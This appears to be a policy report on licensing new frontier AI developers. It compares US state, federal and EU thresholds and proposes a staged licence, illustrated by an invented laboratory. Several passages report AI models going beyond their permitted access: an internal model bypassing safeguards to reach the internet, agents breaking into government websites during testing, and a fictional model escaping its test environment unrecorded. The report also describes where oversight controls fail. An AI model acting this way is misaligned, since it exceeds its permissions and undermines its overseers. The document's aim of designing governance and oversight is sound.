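| Law or bill | Threshold for a safety framework | When the laboratory would need one |
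|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | 18 months after its first sale |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version (a bill) | 10^26 operations, and over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | 4 months after its first sale |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 operations, with no revenue test | Before its first sale |

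The state laws take so long to classify a developer as large because they measure revenue over whole calendar years. The laboratory earns $400 million in 2027, which is below the threshold, and $800 million in 2028, so it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029. xAI released two flagship models in 40 days, so a developer could release many models in those 18 months.

New York places some duties on the laboratory from the start of its training run. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risks, and it must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report covering details such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but the report need not assess the model's dangers. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, California requires a similar basic report.

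These duties are weak for newcomers. New York treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A laboratory whose unreleased model was stolen could therefore leave the theft unreported until somebody was hurt. The Act's penalty section also provides fines only for large developers.

A laboratory that used its model only for its own research and sold nothing would never count as large under these state laws. It wouldn't even have to publish the short report, because that duty begins when another party gets access to the model.

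A new laboratory counts as large from the start if a company with over $500 million in revenue controls it, because the laws add affiliates' revenues together. xAI under SpaceX is an example. The revenue of an investor without control is not included, so Nvidia's investment would not by itself make SSI large. A subsidiary that can use its parent's staff and procedures therefore has more duties than an independent newcomer that has to create its own.

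New York's rules for large developers come closest to a licence. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only names, addresses, contacts and owners, and permission does not depend on whether the company is safe. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. That list would help a regulator overseeing a start-up, because the start-up's investors may be able to overrule it on safety, but a start-up without revenue does not have to file.

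California could correct its thresholds. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Outsiders often know how much money a start-up has raised, so a threshold based on investment would meet that criterion better than one based on undisclosed spending.

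### Europe's terms for small companies

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as risky because of their capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Even a company with no revenue must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model it plans to sell in Europe will cross the threshold. If the company has signed the code of practice, it then has four weeks to complete its safety framework.

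The code lets small companies comply in simpler ways, which may include skipping some reports, and they can ask the EU's AI Office for help. The EU normally calls a company small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Because either financial test is enough, a laboratory with 100 employees, no sales and €5 billion in the bank can qualify, unless a larger company owns a quarter or more of it. These terms are less of a problem than the American exemptions, because the laboratory must still test its model and protect it from theft.

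### The federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close much of the gap in the state laws. It counts revenue over 36 months and checks the total on the first day of each month. The imaginary laboratory would pass $50 million about three weeks after its first sale and count as large on 1 August. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. An earlier federal draft used the $500 million revenue test, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

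But the bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both its revenue and spending requirements, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would still avoid them. It would have to report any theft of its model weights, even if no one was hurt. The commerce secretary could also suspend its training or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

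The FRONTIER Act does not create a licence for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with a revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Because MONITOR's approval would be for a model, a newcomer would not need a track record to get it, but approving models without approving their developers has drawbacks.

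The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer could increase its capabilities or the resources it uses for development. The power to limit growth would be the most useful one for supervising a fast-growing newcomer. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

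*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, is the most restrictive bill. It would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set its rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Its prospects have improved since the Democrats won the midterm elections, though Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, doubts whether moderates will support it. The pause would apply equally to new and established developers, but if existing models stayed on sale, established companies would have income during the pause and a start-up might have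 none.

The Trump administration already decides informally when some models may be released. In its executive order of 2 June, it denied creating a mandatory licence, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions in 2026 amount to one. Informal approval probably favours companies that already deal with officials, because a newcomer cannot look up the conditions or how long a decision will take.

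### Earlier licensing plans

Older plans for licences have little to say about newcomers:

- The 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues is the only one here to include money for smaller organisations, through subsidies.
- The framework that senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023 would have an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Developers would need programmes for managing risk, testing models and reporting incidents.
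- ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed separate licences for training, computing facilities and new applications in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The first two depend on computing power rather than a company's age or income.

None of the three offers a restricted first licence like the one for British banks, scales its fees to a company's size or admits existing developers automatically. Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require government testing before release for any developer above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The requirement would apply equally to developers without revenue.

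The FRONTIER Act gives established companies a small advantage. A developer that was already large when the bill became law would have a year to publish its framework, whereas one that became large two years later would have 90 days. The difference is defensible because the later company would know the rules in advance, but it would have to write its first framework during its first months of sales.

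### Would a licence protect the incumbents?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, leaving everyone dependent on models with the same weaknesses. They also expected enforcement to fail, because falling costs would let more and more people train powerful models.

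Supporters of licensing reply that high thresholds spare most start-ups. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, makes this point about the bill's spending test. Training costs support the reply. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A hypothetical $20 million licence application would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run, and nearly all the companies that could not afford the application could not afford the run either.

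Exempting developers below a threshold doesn't help the few newcomers that could challenge the established developers, because they would be above any sensible threshold. Delay would probably hurt them more than fees. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If a newcomer's first model matched the best closed models and then waited six months for approval, customers might be able to download something better for free by the time it went on sale. An established company would face the same wait but could sell its older products in the meantime.

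The narrow gap also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about enforcement, though not quite for the reason they gave. Training frontier models has become more expensive, but companies that can afford it give away models that are nearly as good. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that free models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If a regulator refused a newcomer a licence because criminals might misuse its model, the criminals could have a free model of similar ability within about half a year. The refusal would still prevent accidents inside the newcomer's laboratory, and it would do more good if the newcomer were far ahead of the free models.

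Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would eventually cover routine work while missing smaller models that were just as dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt routine work but not bring in dangerous smaller models. Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes regulating the large companies behind the most powerful models instead of setting thresholds for the models. That would include well-funded newcomers only if "large" depended on what a company could afford to build as well as what it had sold.

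Neither approach deals easily with a start-up that retrains someone else's model. New York counts a developer as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, so a start-up that downloaded a model three months behind the frontier and cheaply removed its safeguards would not count.

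## What would a staged licence for a new AI developer look like?

A new British bank can start with a restricted licence and receive a full one once it is fully set up. No AI law now in force offers new developers a similar first stage. A government could create one by limiting a start-up's activity at first and easing the limits as the start-up produced evidence of safety. Researchers and legislators have already published parts of such a design.

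### Gates on paper

According to Lawfare, a government can either grant one licence before development begins, with conditions that last through training and release, or require separate licences with terms for each stage.

Most published plans include checks at several stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would place them at training, at the release of weights and at the opening of an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model. Before development began, the developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the model would be safe enough to release. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a plan from four US senators, would require developers to give notice before training and to get one of several tiers of licence before release. ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations. *Certified Safe*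 (2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier AI, notes that the heads of OpenAI and the research organisation RAND both supported licensing before the US Senate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in the rules themselves. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and perhaps eventually get approval in advance.

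None of these steps depends on how much a particular company has demonstrated. The four stages below do, but they are this report's own, and no government has proposed them in this form. They combine the published gates with the caps, hold points and growth triggers that regulators of reactors, airlines and banks have used. All the numbers are illustrative.

### Four stages

| | 1. Early contact | 2. Limited training | 3. Limited release | 4. Full licence |
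|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted activity | Hiring, building, training small models | Training larger models for internal use | Selling access through the developer's own servers | Training and general release |
| Computing power per run | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 4 × 10^26 operations | No fixed cap |
| Internal use | No extra limit | After 30 days of testing | After 30 days of testing | After 30 days of testing, for models well beyond the last one |
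| Users | No limit for small models | Staff and approved testers | 100,000, rising to 1 million | No cap |
| Release of weights | Small models only | None | None | Separate approval for each model |

The second table shows how a developer would enter each stage, and how it could leave.

| | 1. Early contact | 2. Limited training | 3. Limited release | 4. Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to enter | Names of owners, funds, computing contracts | Filled safety posts, owners' agreement, a halted run, a security test | Training logs, incident records, unannounced exercises, tests of the model | Incident records from public use, an outside audit, more exercises |
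| Next hold point | First run above 10^25 operations | First internal use, then first outside user | Each rise in the user cap | Each doubling of total computing power |
| Time limit | None for the company; four months for the regulator to decide on stage 2 | 12 months, with one extension of six | 18 months, with one extension of six | Complete review every three years |
| Grounds for going back | False information cancels the registration | A stolen model or a hidden incident stops all large runs | Safeguards fail in use, or safety posts stay vacant | A serious incident or a failed growth review |

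Early contact is closer to registration than to a licence, since small models would need no permission. A company would have to register when it signed for enough chips to train a model above 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is about 3,200 Nvidia H100s. This would cover a start-up with billions of dollars and no sales, and the chip supplier's records could confirm how many chips it had signed for. Inspectors would get to know the company during this stage, but different inspectors should decide on its application, because ONR's experience with NNB GenCo shows how easily a regulator can end up judging arrangements it helped to design.

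The caps let the regulator license a developer with less evidence that it is safe. When admitting an unsafe developer is nineteen times as bad as refusing a safe one, the probability that the applicant is unsafe has to be below 5% to justify a licence, which a newcomer can hardly show. If the caps make admitting an unsafe developer only twice as bad, the probability has to be below 33%.

Whether caps can reduce the ratio that far depends on the danger. A cap on users doesn't reduce the danger from theft, so the second stage has to rely mainly on the limit on computing power, which keeps the newcomer's models behind the frontier. A thief gains little from a model that is no better than one anybody can download, so the regulator could base this limit on the best downloadable models and raise it as they improve.

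Release of weights comes last because a regulator can send a developer back from a million users to none, but can't recall copies.

### Why a yearly review comes too late

If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a growth trigger at each doubling would bring two reviews a year. With only an annual review, inspectors would find a company with four times the computing power it had at the last one. In general, a company whose computing power grows by a factor of g each year would have log₂(g) reviews a year. SSI's planned tenfold growth would bring 3.3 reviews a year, or one about every 16 weeks.

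A company may keep growing while it is under review. During a four-month review, a company growing fourfold a year becomes 59% bigger. One growing tenfold a year more than doubles, so it passes the next trigger before the inspectors finish the current review.

A developer therefore has to stop growing at the trigger until the review ends, and the review has to be short. Six weeks might be enough if inspectors looked only at what had changed, as ONR did when it reassessed Sizewell C Limited. A six-week stop at each doubling would reduce fourfold annual growth to about threefold. A company could avoid the stop by asking for its review early, but inspectors would then assess it when it was somewhat smaller than at the trigger.

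Computing power is easy to verify, but it is only a proxy for danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* warns that a rule can become useless or harmful when its proxy stops working as its drafters intended, and examines computing thresholds as one such proxy. A developer with better training methods can get a more capable model from the same chips. The dangerous change may also be something other than a change in size, as it was at ValuJet, whose fatal cargo came from a new contractor working on a new type of aircraft.

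A few other events should bring a review as well:

- a change in who controls the company
- a new contractor for security or computing
- the departure of someone in a named safety post
- a model that does much better than its predecessor on tests of dangerous capabilities

The draft SAFE AI Act's power to limit a developer's growth would give a regulator a legal basis for some of this.

### Larkfield's thirty-three months

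Larkfield is an invented laboratory. Two researchers from an established developer found it, and they plan to increase its computing power fourfold a year.

| Month | Chips | Staff | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 40 | Registers and enters stage 1 |
| 7 | 8,000 | 80 | Enters stage 2 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 110 | Finishes its first large run, of 2.5 × 10^25 operations |
| 12 | 16,000 | 160 | Passes its first growth review |
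| 13 | 16,000 | 170 | Fails its review for release |
| 17 | 16,000 | 180 | Enters stage 3 with a cap of 100,000 users |
| 19 | 32,000 | 250 | Passes its second growth review |
| 22 | 32,000 | 300 | A software company buys 60% of it |
| 25 | 32,000 | 310 | Resumes growth under the new owner |
| 33 | 64,000 | 450 | Receives a full licence |

Larkfield applied for the second stage in month 5. Inspectors read its owners' agreement and found that the main investor could overrule any halt that cost more than $5 million. Renting 8,000 chips for two weeks at $2 an hour each costs about $5.4 million, so the investor could have overruled almost any long halt. The founders renegotiated the clause, which took most of the two months before they got the licence.

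During the release review in month 13, an inspector arrived unannounced at three o'clock on a Sunday morning and asked the engineer on duty to stop a training run. The engineer was authorised to do so but lacked access, because her permissions had lapsed when Larkfield moved to a larger data centre the month before. Stopping the run took nine hours. The growth review in month 12 had checked the list of permissions without testing them. Inspectors also sampled staff messages and found that a model had reached the internet from a test environment in month 10, which the incident log did not record.

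The regulator refused the release and froze Larkfield at 16,000 chips. Larkfield could keep training at that scale, but it had expected to start selling and was paying about $23 million a month in rent.

Suppose a safe laboratory fails an exercise of this kind 10% of the time and an unsafe one fails 50% of the time. If the regulator began with even odds that Larkfield was unsafe, one failure raises that probability to 83%. One later pass lowers it only to 74%, but four passes lower it to 32%, just under the 33% limit for a capped release. The regulator therefore ran four different exercises between months 13 and 17. It would have learned little from repeating the first, since any company can fix one engineer's permissions.

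A full licence, with its limit of 5%, would take eight passes. Relying on clean releases alone would take much longer, because Larkfield would need 26 of them to go from 32% to below 5%. That figure uses the rates assumed earlier, with incidents in 2% of a safe developer's releases and 10% of an unsafe developer's. The calculation treats each exercise as independent and the company as permanently safe or unsafe. Real exercises overlap, so the passes are weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. A company can also improve, which is the reason for sending it back.

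The sale in month 22 was harder to judge. The buyer wanted its own head of products to decide on releases and planned to merge Larkfield's security team with its own. Two of the five people in named safety posts resigned. The regulator let the new owner keep the licence rather than apply again, because Larkfield's 400,000 customers were using a model that had not changed. But it froze the user cap and barred larger training runs until the buyer had filled both posts and agreed that Larkfield's head of safety could stop a release, which took three months.

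Larkfield then passed four more exercises and received its full licence. The probability that it was unsafe had fallen to 4% by the formula, but that figure is too low because half of the passes dated from before the sale. A cautious regulator would have asked for two or three more exercises.

Without licensing, Larkfield might have started selling in month 11, so licensing delayed it by about six months, four of which were due to Larkfield's own failure.

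### Pauses that companies have already taken

Established developers have recently tried some of these measures without a law requiring them. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This resembles going back a stage after an incident, except that the company itself decided to stop.

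The US government did something similar in June, when it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A government can evidently restrict even very valuable companies. With a staged licence, the company would at least know in advance what could cause this.

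In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents these as first steps towards a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits and the pace of the whole frontier. Under the law he proposes, the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it.

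Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue, although the true figure may be slightly higher. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

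*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait causing a 37-day delay. Researchers lose little time because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. But Gould and Bostock used the same model of AI progress as Lifland, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

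The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly small. He imagines six more generations of Claude before the critical point, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

These criticisms are fair if the purpose is to slow AI down, but a hold point in a licence is meant to give people time to find a fault before anyone relies on the model. Two weeks may be enough to find some faults, even if it hardly changes the date of superintelligence. The greater weakness of Anthropic's wait, as a template for a licence, is that it ends after a fixed time. The promise, as worded, doesn't make the research depend on what the company finds in those two weeks.

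The cost to Anthropic seems to have been bearable. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models while it waited, whereas Larkfield had nothing to sell before month 17.

### Harm inside the laboratory

A cap on users does not prevent damage that a model causes before it has any users. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed that month that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Testing is therefore hazardous, and the 30 days of tests before internal use would carry risk too.

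annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives the most concrete published design for this hold point. A developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model, and its hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, 10 at first and perhaps 90 later. In an emergency the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

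The hash would reveal a test on the wrong version of the model, which might otherwise go unnoticed, and the fixed wait removes the temptation to cut testing short. But neither would stop a model that escaped on the first day of testing, so the developer would have to show before the run that its test machines were isolated from the internet and from the rest of its network. Larkfield's incomplete incident log suggests why inspectors should test this isolation themselves.

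Evaluators who work inside the company could help enforce the wait. Amodei wants every developer to give them roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic has begun to do so. They would probably notice if half the research staff were using a model still in its testing period, but they might miss a single engineer using it, or someone who had stolen it. Internal use would remain the weakest part of the staged licence even with all these measures.

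### Probation without end, and money already spent

A cautious regulator could keep a newcomer in the second stage for years by repeatedly adding requirements. It therefore needs to fix the requirements for each stage at the start, add to them only because of new information, and decide by a deadline. If the regulator misses the deadline, the company should stay at its current stage, get its fee back and have its case decided by an independent panel within a month. This would be better than automatic promotion, which could let an unsafe company through, or automatic refusal, which could punish a safe one for the regulator's delay.

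This should reduce delays caused by neglect. It would do less to stop officials from refusing licences because they fear blame, since they can refuse on time and give respectable reasons. Publishing those reasons would let others see whether the regulator treated similar companies alike.

A deadline can also lead a regulator to approve a company before it has fixed its weaknesses. To avoid a repeat of Hinkley Point C, the regulator should make fixing each serious weakness a written requirement for the next stage.

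The opposite problem arises when investors have spent so much that the regulator is afraid to stop the company. Larkfield's first large run cost about $35 million in chip rent. A run of the same length on the 64,000 chips it has in month 33 would cost eight times as much, about $280 million. The regulator should therefore ask its hardest questions before the first large run, when a refusal wastes the least money. It should also have milder penalties than closure, such as freezing the number of chips or users, because officials are more likely to use a penalty that doesn't destroy the company. Inspectors who have worked with the company for years should not have the final say.

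These measures would probably help with a start-up of Larkfield's size. They would protect less well against political pressure to favour a company that employs thousands of people or that a government regards as a national champion.

### Sudden jumps

A small increase in computing power can make a model much more dangerous, because the model may gain an ability that its predecessor lacked. A regulator can therefore ask for tests at checkpoints during training as well as at the end. Under annawang's proposal, a whole family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Many established companies already have something similar, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in every policy it studied. A licence could turn a company's own thresholds into hold points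 that the company could not relax without permission.

Frequent testing should catch an ability that grows over several weeks, but it will miss one that the tests don't cover or that appears only when a customer connects the model to new tools.

The step from limited to full release is also large. Going from 100,000 users to 100 million takes ten doublings, and a full review at each would be excessive. The cap on users could instead double automatically as long as the rate of serious incidents per user stayed below a stated level, with inspectors returning at every third doubling. This works for common kinds of misuse, but a rare catastrophe would not appear in the incident rate until it happened.

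### Who would do the reviews?

The number of inspectors looks manageable. If ten developers each grew fourfold a year, they would trigger 20 growth reviews a year. Six inspectors spending six weeks on each review would need 720 working weeks, or about 16 full-time staff. Decisions on stages, exercises and incidents might triple the staff needed, and fees on a handful of very rich companies could pay for them.

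Skilled people will be harder to find than money. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so the companies will be competing with one another, and with any new regulator, for the same few specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a framework that OpenAI proposed in June, also pointed out that most of what such a system needs does not exist yet, including ways to measure risk, definitions of thresholds and institutions to assess it. Lifland supports letting governments block a model but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of the science.

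If companies could not grow until their review was complete, a shortage of inspectors would slow them down instead of leaving them unsupervised. American hauliers, by contrast, can keep their trucks running when an audit is late. Stopping growth would give the industry a reason to support a well-funded regulator, but also to press for superficial reviews. Fees would solve the staffing problem within a few years but would not make the tests reliable. Until the tests improve, a full licence would be weaker evidence of safety than its name implies.

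### Companies that go abroad

A laboratory could try to avoid the caps by training its model in another country. The licensing country can require a licence from any developer that sells there, wherever the training took place, much as the EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market. It can also make its cloud companies check a customer's licence before renting out a large number of chips. It could accept reviews from countries with similar standards to spare companies a second one.

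A company that needs American or European customers would probably comply. These measures would do little about a company that gives its weights away or one that a foreign government funds. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Lifland thinks that a slowdown of several years is necessary and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow one without an agreement. A national licence can make the developers within its reach safer, but it is not a good way to deal with the rest.

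### Should incumbents face the same triggers?

The reasons for reviewing Larkfield at 16,000 chips apply even more strongly to a company that goes from one million chips to two. Its safety record also becomes less informative as it hires, and an accident there could affect far more people. In Britain, the same licence condition requires both new and decades-old nuclear operators to control reorganisations.

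The same triggers should therefore apply to new and established companies, though the reviews can differ. A company with several years of records can answer many questions from its logs, so inspectors could concentrate on what had changed. Growth triggers would fit the Carnegie Endowment proposal to regulate large companies instead of models, as long as the triggers applied to a company's total computing power.

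Exempting incumbents from the stop at each doubling would protect them from newcomers, who would still have to stop, and would leave the most capable models with the least supervision. Incumbents can fairly object that stopping would slow them while foreign rivals caught up, but they can shorten the delay by applying early, and they have income while they wait.

The scheme would also need rules for developers already operating when the law began. They could keep their products on sale and have a year to pass the same review as Larkfield, with a cap on further growth until they did. A company that failed would go to whichever stage it qualified for. Putting all existing developers straight into the fourth stage would reward companies for having grown before anyone checked them. The regulator would have to add up the computing power of a whole corporate group, because an existing developer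 could otherwise move its growth into a subsidiary and present that subsidiary as a new company.
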